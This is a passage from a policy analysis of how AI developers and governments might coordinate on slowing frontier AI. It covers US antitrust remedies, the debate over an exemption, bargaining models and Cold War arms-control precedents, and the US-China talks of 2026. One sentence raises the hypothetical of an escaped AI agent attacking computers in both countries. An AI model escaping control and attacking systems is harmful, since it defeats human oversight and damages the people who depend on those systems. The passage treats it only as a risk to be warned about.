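There is good evidence that AI companies worry about antitrust law. Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that clearer rules would help determine whether and how developers could collaborate on safety standards. The same worry prompted the Frontier Model Forum to ask Congress for guidance, and it partly explains why the chemical industry was reluctant to penalise members of Responsible Care.

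There appears to be no public case of an AI company abandoning a safety project on antitrust advice from its lawyers. Such cases may still exist, because legal advice is confidential and companies don't announce meetings they decided not to hold. But companies that want an exemption have a reason to exaggerate the law's effect. The three companies planning the standards authority carried on after the lawsuit, so the threat of litigation has not prevented talks about standards, though it may well have prevented talks about limits on training.

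### Ways to reduce the legal risk

| Remedy | Who has to act | Could it cover a slowdown? | Effect on private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Department of Justice and FTC | Yes, but only as guidance | Does not stop them |
| Business review letter | Department of Justice, at the companies' request | Yes, if it approves the plan | Does not stop them |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The companies, by notifying both agencies | No | Limits damages |
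| Statutory exemption | Congress | Yes, if the law says so | Stops those it covers |
| Government mandate | Congress, or an agency with the power | Yes | Removes most grounds for them |

Guidelines are probably the easiest remedy to obtain. The two agencies had joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors from 2000 until December 2024, when they withdrew them as outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. The agencies could use new guidelines to explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason, but they do not appear to have issued any yet.

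In a business review letter, the Department of Justice tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. In 2000 it used one to clear a plan for electricity companies to exchange information about cyber threats. AI developers requesting a letter would have to describe their plan in detail, so the process would suit a standards body better than an arrangement they were still negotiating.

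The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the antitrust agencies are also liable only for actual damages, rather than triple damages. The law covers much of what joint safety testing involves but excludes agreements to restrict output. Since 2004 it has also covered organisations that develop standards, though not the companies that take part in them, so a standards authority might have more protection than the companies that founded it. Felstead suggests amending the act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce risk, under a public process with a time limit and regular review.

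For a full exemption, he points to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets competitors exchange information about cyber threats. Some AI safety information may already qualify. But Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and then renewed it only temporarily, so it is an unreliable basis for a permanent arrangement between developers.

The Defense Production Act allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies in the interest of national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. An agreement on AI would need the administration's support.

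### The case for an exemption and the case against

Supporters of an exemption argue that customers can reward a company for a better model but have little reason to pay for reducing a risk that falls on everyone. If each developer is afraid to slow down alone and the law forbids them to slow down together, they will keep going even if all of them would rather stop. A developer's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation as well as the final verdict. Felstead thinks these arguments justify a narrow mechanism with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion, but not a general exemption.

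Opponents of an antitrust exemption argue that the companies could use it to protect their profits. A joint slowdown would save developers money on computing and let them sell existing models for longer. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they want safety talks to go ahead under a better structure. Karpf points out that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

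Ferguson made the most precise version of this charge on 15 September, in what he called a personal opinion. He said that companies asking for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time want barriers that protect them from new competitors, and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). If three leading developers slowed down voluntarily, they would lose ground to Meta, Chinese companies and anyone else who stayed out, so they would be unlikely to gain a monopoly. But if the law also held those competitors back, the leaders could slow down and keep their lead.

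The politics in Washington are unfavourable to an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. This request goes well beyond the narrow waiver for safety conversations that Amodei described in September, which makes the critics' suspicions easier to understand.

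Antitrust specialists object more to the exemption than to safety cooperation itself. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, published answers from a politically mixed group of them in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the *Professional Engineers* decision might prevent the agencies from weighing safety against competition at all, and preferred guidance because it is easier to correct than a statute. A third saw no need for special treatment under antitrust law and wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber did not say how many people answered, so the answers can't be treated as a poll of the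 profession.

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. That seems right for testing, warnings about threats and most standards, but not for an enforceable agreement to slow down. Private plaintiffs could still sue over such an agreement despite guidelines and review letters, and the research act does not cover agreements to limit output.

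A government mandate is the simplest solution to that problem, because a company that obeys a binding law has not conspired with anyone. The waiting period and other rules that Amodei proposed in November would work this way. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, because American courts protect joint requests to the government even when the result would reduce competition. However, a mandate does not answer Ferguson's objection, since a badly written one could exclude competitors more effectively than any private agreement. A mandate would be easier to defend if its requirements depended on what a model can do rather than on who built it, and if officials with no stake in the companies decided which models it covered.

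## Contact and agreements between the United States and China

A law passed in Washington cannot bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other Chinese developer, and many American arguments against slowing down rest on the fear of losing to them. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, President Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. Any agreement to pace frontier AI would probably have to include both countries, but most of the ties that might support such an agreement are weaker between them than within the United States.

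American and Chinese developers share few institutions. The Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese member, and the AI summits bring the two groups together about once a year. No court has authority over both sides, so neither could sue the other for breaking a promise to pause.

Either government can also overrule its own companies. Suppose a developer has a discount factor δ of 0.72, as in the earlier example, and each government has a 10 per cent chance per round of making its company abandon a deal. The developer's δ falls to 0.72 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.58, which is still above the threshold of 0.5 but below the 0.6 needed to make cooperation worth trying with a rival that is equally likely to cooperate or defect. But a deal between governments could bind every developer in both countries, including those that stay out of voluntary bodies.

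Developers' conduct is also harder to observe across the border. METR's staff work inside Anthropic, but no evaluator from either country is known to have similar access to a developer in the other. Many Chinese companies publish their model weights, so outsiders can test the finished models more thoroughly than most American ones. But published weights don't reveal how large the next training run is or which tests the company skipped.

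### Choosing an agreement and keeping it

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models both how two states choose an agreement and whether they keep it. The states first bargain over two possible deals. Each prefers a different one, but both would rather have either deal than none, and non-cooperation harms both until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the chosen deal sets the reward for mutual cooperation, R.

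In the second phase, a deal holds under the same condition as before, including the effect of a detection lag, but each state now has to meet that condition separately. The state with the worse deal has a lower R and so a stronger reason to cheat, which makes lopsided deals harder to enforce.

The states have no reason to bargain seriously if neither deal would last, and nothing to bargain over if only one would. They have a reason to hold out for the deal they prefer only when both would last, because the state that gets its preferred deal then benefits from the better terms for a long time.

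Suppose a joint slowdown in AI would be worth 1 point a year, split between the United States and China. One proposal restricts Chinese training more and gives the United States 0.6 points and China 0.4. The other restricts American training more and gives China 0.6 points and the United States 0.4. Without a deal, each side loses 0.2 points a year. A side that holds out another year for the proposal it prefers forgoes the 0.4 points it could have had and loses 0.2, so it ends the year 0.6 points worse off. If its rival then gives in, it gains an extra 0.2 points in every later year.

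Neither side knows when the other will give in. In an equilibrium with delay, each is indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer, and the average wait is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x − y is the difference between the two deals (0.2), c₁ and c₂ are what each side loses per year without a deal, and r is the rate at which later payoffs lose value. The table assumes that a cheater gets 1.5 points a year until the other side finds out.

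| Value today of 1 point a year from now | Longest detection lag at which both deals hold | Average wait for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 5 months | 2 months |
| 0.61 | 10 months | 4 months |
| 0.90 | 4.4 years | 20 months |
| 0.95 | 8.7 years | 40 months |

When the two sides care more about the future, their agreement can survive a longer delay in detecting violations, but they also take longer to reach it.

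One reply to this argument is that real negotiators can compromise, since a cap on computing power can be set at any level. Fearon accepts that two fully informed sides would then usually agree at once. But if neither knows how badly the other needs a deal, each may still hold out to look as though it can wait, and bargaining theory does not clearly predict how long that lasts. More moderate proposals would still shorten the delay. If one deal gave the two sides 0.55 and 0.45 and the other gave the reverse, the wait would fall from 20 months to 9.

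The model also has other equilibria in which one side is likely to give in immediately, and Fearon predicts costly standoffs only in some cases. Standoffs are less likely when the sides lose more by going without a deal. If each side lost 0.7 points a year instead of 0.2, perhaps because a serious accident had frightened both, the 20-month delay would fall to 11 months.

A third remedy is to make a short agreement, so that each side has less to gain by holding out for better terms. The two countries might slow AI development for one year and then negotiate again. This works only if they don't expect the first year's terms to become permanent. A short agreement also becomes harder to enforce as it nears its end. Deadlines also discourage holding out if both sides believe in them. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, the last important concessions came in May 1967, shortly before the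 American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out.

Fearon's main historical case is the nuclear arms race. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. Dulles knew the race was expensive but expected the Soviet Union to give in first. The bargaining model explains why two patient rivals kept racing, which the repeated prisoner's dilemma alone does not.

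Monitoring was also an obstacle. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for six years over a ban on all nuclear tests and got stuck on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow. Nikita Khrushchev suspected that inspectors would spy, and told an American envoy, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, so each side could check the other's compliance without inspectors. Chinese and American AI developers would probably share Khrushchev's suspicion if asked to admit evaluators from the other country.

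### What two Cold War bodies achieved

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other and sometimes collided. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two sides signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, according to *Incidents at Sea Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. The agreement prohibits mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each navy gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activities and reports incidents through naval attachés, and the two meet every year to review what happened. The first annual meeting led to a 1973 protocol that also protected non-military ships, according to the same history.

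It is hard to say how many incidents the agreement has prevented. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) called the close encounters between Russian and American forces in spring 2016 rare hiccups in the agreement's 44 years.

The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA) survived serious disputes. The United States alleged six Soviet violations in eight days in April 1980, a few months after the invasion of Afghanistan. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) reports that American officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché, and that the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review after two more incidents. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet Union dissolved, and the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records one in May 2021.

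The agreement failed to prevent incidents that its rules did not cover or that one side caused deliberately. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes that it excluded encounters between submarines at American insistence. An American and a Russian submarine collided near Murmansk in 1992. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail there. The navies reaffirmed the agreement in June 2016, but Stars and Stripes (2016) reported two more close encounters in the Mediterranean within about a month. The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy built.

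The Standing Consultative Commission came closer to policing an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union created it in December 1972 to deal with questions about their new limits on missiles and missile defences. Delegations met in private at least twice a year. In 1976 the Soviet side admitted that it was late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers. It agreed that no more submarines carrying replacement missiles would begin sea trials until it had caught up, and it kept its word. The United States reduced the size of shelters over its missile silos after the Soviet side complained that they blocked the view from satellites.

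Both sides wanted to settle these disputes, and satellites let each check what the other had said. The commission had much less success with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American satellites spotted in 1983. Its location violated the treaty on missile defences. Soviet officials maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit the violation until 1989. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, thought the commission had become a way of covering up Soviet violations.

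The United States and the Soviet Union could comply fully with their 1972 agreement and still race. It froze the number of missile launchers, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. A cap on the size of AI training runs could similarly lead developers to put more effort into better algorithms.

The United States and China have held their own consultations on military safety at sea since 1998, with less reassuring results. The consultations did not prevent the 2001 collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter, after which China held the American crew for 11 days. China cancelled them in August 2022 because the speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. When a government withdraws contact as a punishment,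 both sides lose a way to explain their actions when misunderstandings are most likely.

### Scientists and Chinese developers

Unofficial meetings are less exposed to such quarrels because the participants do not speak for their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, since October 2023. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI and Anthropic also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023.

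Meetings between American and Chinese scientists can give both sides a common vocabulary and some idea of which worries the other takes seriously. The participants cannot promise that a company or an army will respect a red line, and it is hard to trace any decision to delay a model to what they said there.

The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but was not among the 12 companies that had published a safety framework by March 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments organised by the government-backed AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and support safety research. Unlike the Seoul text, these commitments did not require a company to state the level of risk at which it would stop developing or deploying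 a model. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that did set thresholds for severe risks.

The Chinese and American promises are similar enough to be a starting point for common standards. They also have similar weaknesses, since the companies mostly judge their own compliance. An American rival has even less reason to rely on a Chinese promise, because the customers, journalists and officials who might punish a breach are mostly in China. Chinese regulators require tests before a company releases a chatbot to the public, but these mostly cover prohibited content.

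### The talks of 2026

The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not arrange a second round. That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement.

Contact became more frequent in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two leaders had signed nothing.

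At the September summit in Washington, the two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both put these commitments in writing, in nearly identical texts, although the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House also wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), while Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has "in November 2026". The Chinese list adds that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

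Neither text limits what anyone may build. Berkowitz noted it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. There also appears to be no public account of the exchange planned for November, apart from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November.

That meeting lasted about an hour, and most of what is known about what it achieved on AI comes from what Americans said afterwards. The two leaders agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

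The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not include either agreement. It reports only Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Because that understanding is oral and only one side has described it, it is a poor basis for a trigger strategy.

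The leaders are due to meet in Miami in mid-December, for the fourth time in 2026. Meeting this often shortens the time between rounds of contact, but it depends heavily on the two leaders. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029. An annual review run by officials, like the one the two navies had, could survive a change of president more easily.

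### Restraint or cover for racing

Supporters of contact want the two countries to get used to talking before they need to. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make this case for the incident channel in *Before the first AI crisis*. The channel's clearest benefit would be fewer false alarms. In the earlier example with an 80 per cent chance of detecting cheating, two careful parties that wrongly suspected each other in 20 per cent of rounds averaged 2.24 points a round. If explanations through the channel halved the false alarms without making cheating harder to detect, the average would rise to 2.71. The channel could also carry urgent warnings, for example about an escaped AI agent attacking computers in both countries.

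Sceptics think talks let both governments appear responsible while they continue to race. There is some Cold War evidence for this view, since Dulles backed a 1955 proposal for mutual aerial inspection partly to deflect public pressure for arms control. Fearon's model also predicts vague agreements when neither side thinks it could enforce a precise one, and the statements from Shenzhen fit that description. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the May summit that strategic competition between the two countries had not changed.

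The historical record suggests that contact can settle disputes that both sides want settled and may help prevent accidents, but it offers little reason to expect contact alone to slow a race. This does not make the talks harmful, though they would be if governments used them as an excuse not to regulate their own developers. Trump rejected global AI regulation on the day he met Xi (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

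Export controls put the most strain on contact and agreements between the two countries. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. This dispute did not stop the leaders from meeting.

Export controls can support restraint to some extent. They limit AI training in China without requiring trust or inspections, and they give the United States something to offer in exchange for verified caution. But the current controls apply however carefully a Chinese developer behaves, so they give developers no incentive to be careful.

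Export controls also encourage each side to think its position will improve with time. Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in chips and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Dulles reasoned similarly in 1955. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators expect further controls to push China's companies towards self-sufficiency. If both governments expect to bargain from a stronger position later, both have a reason to wait.

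A side that expects to fall behind may be even harder to reassure. In a model by the political scientist Dustin Tingley, a party that expects its rival to gain bargaining strength is more likely to choose damaging conflict the more it values the future, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit that strength later. American officials may fear that China would exploit the strength it gained from buying better chips, and Chinese officials may fear that the United States would exploit a lead preserved by a slowdown.

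The two governments could begin with measures that don't change their relative AI capabilities, such as a written list of incidents that each must report and a fixed yearly review of how well the channel has worked. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that starting with easier subjects, such as farm trade, could build trust. A limit on training would be much harder to agree on, because the two sides would have to decide how to share the burden and how to check each other's data centres.
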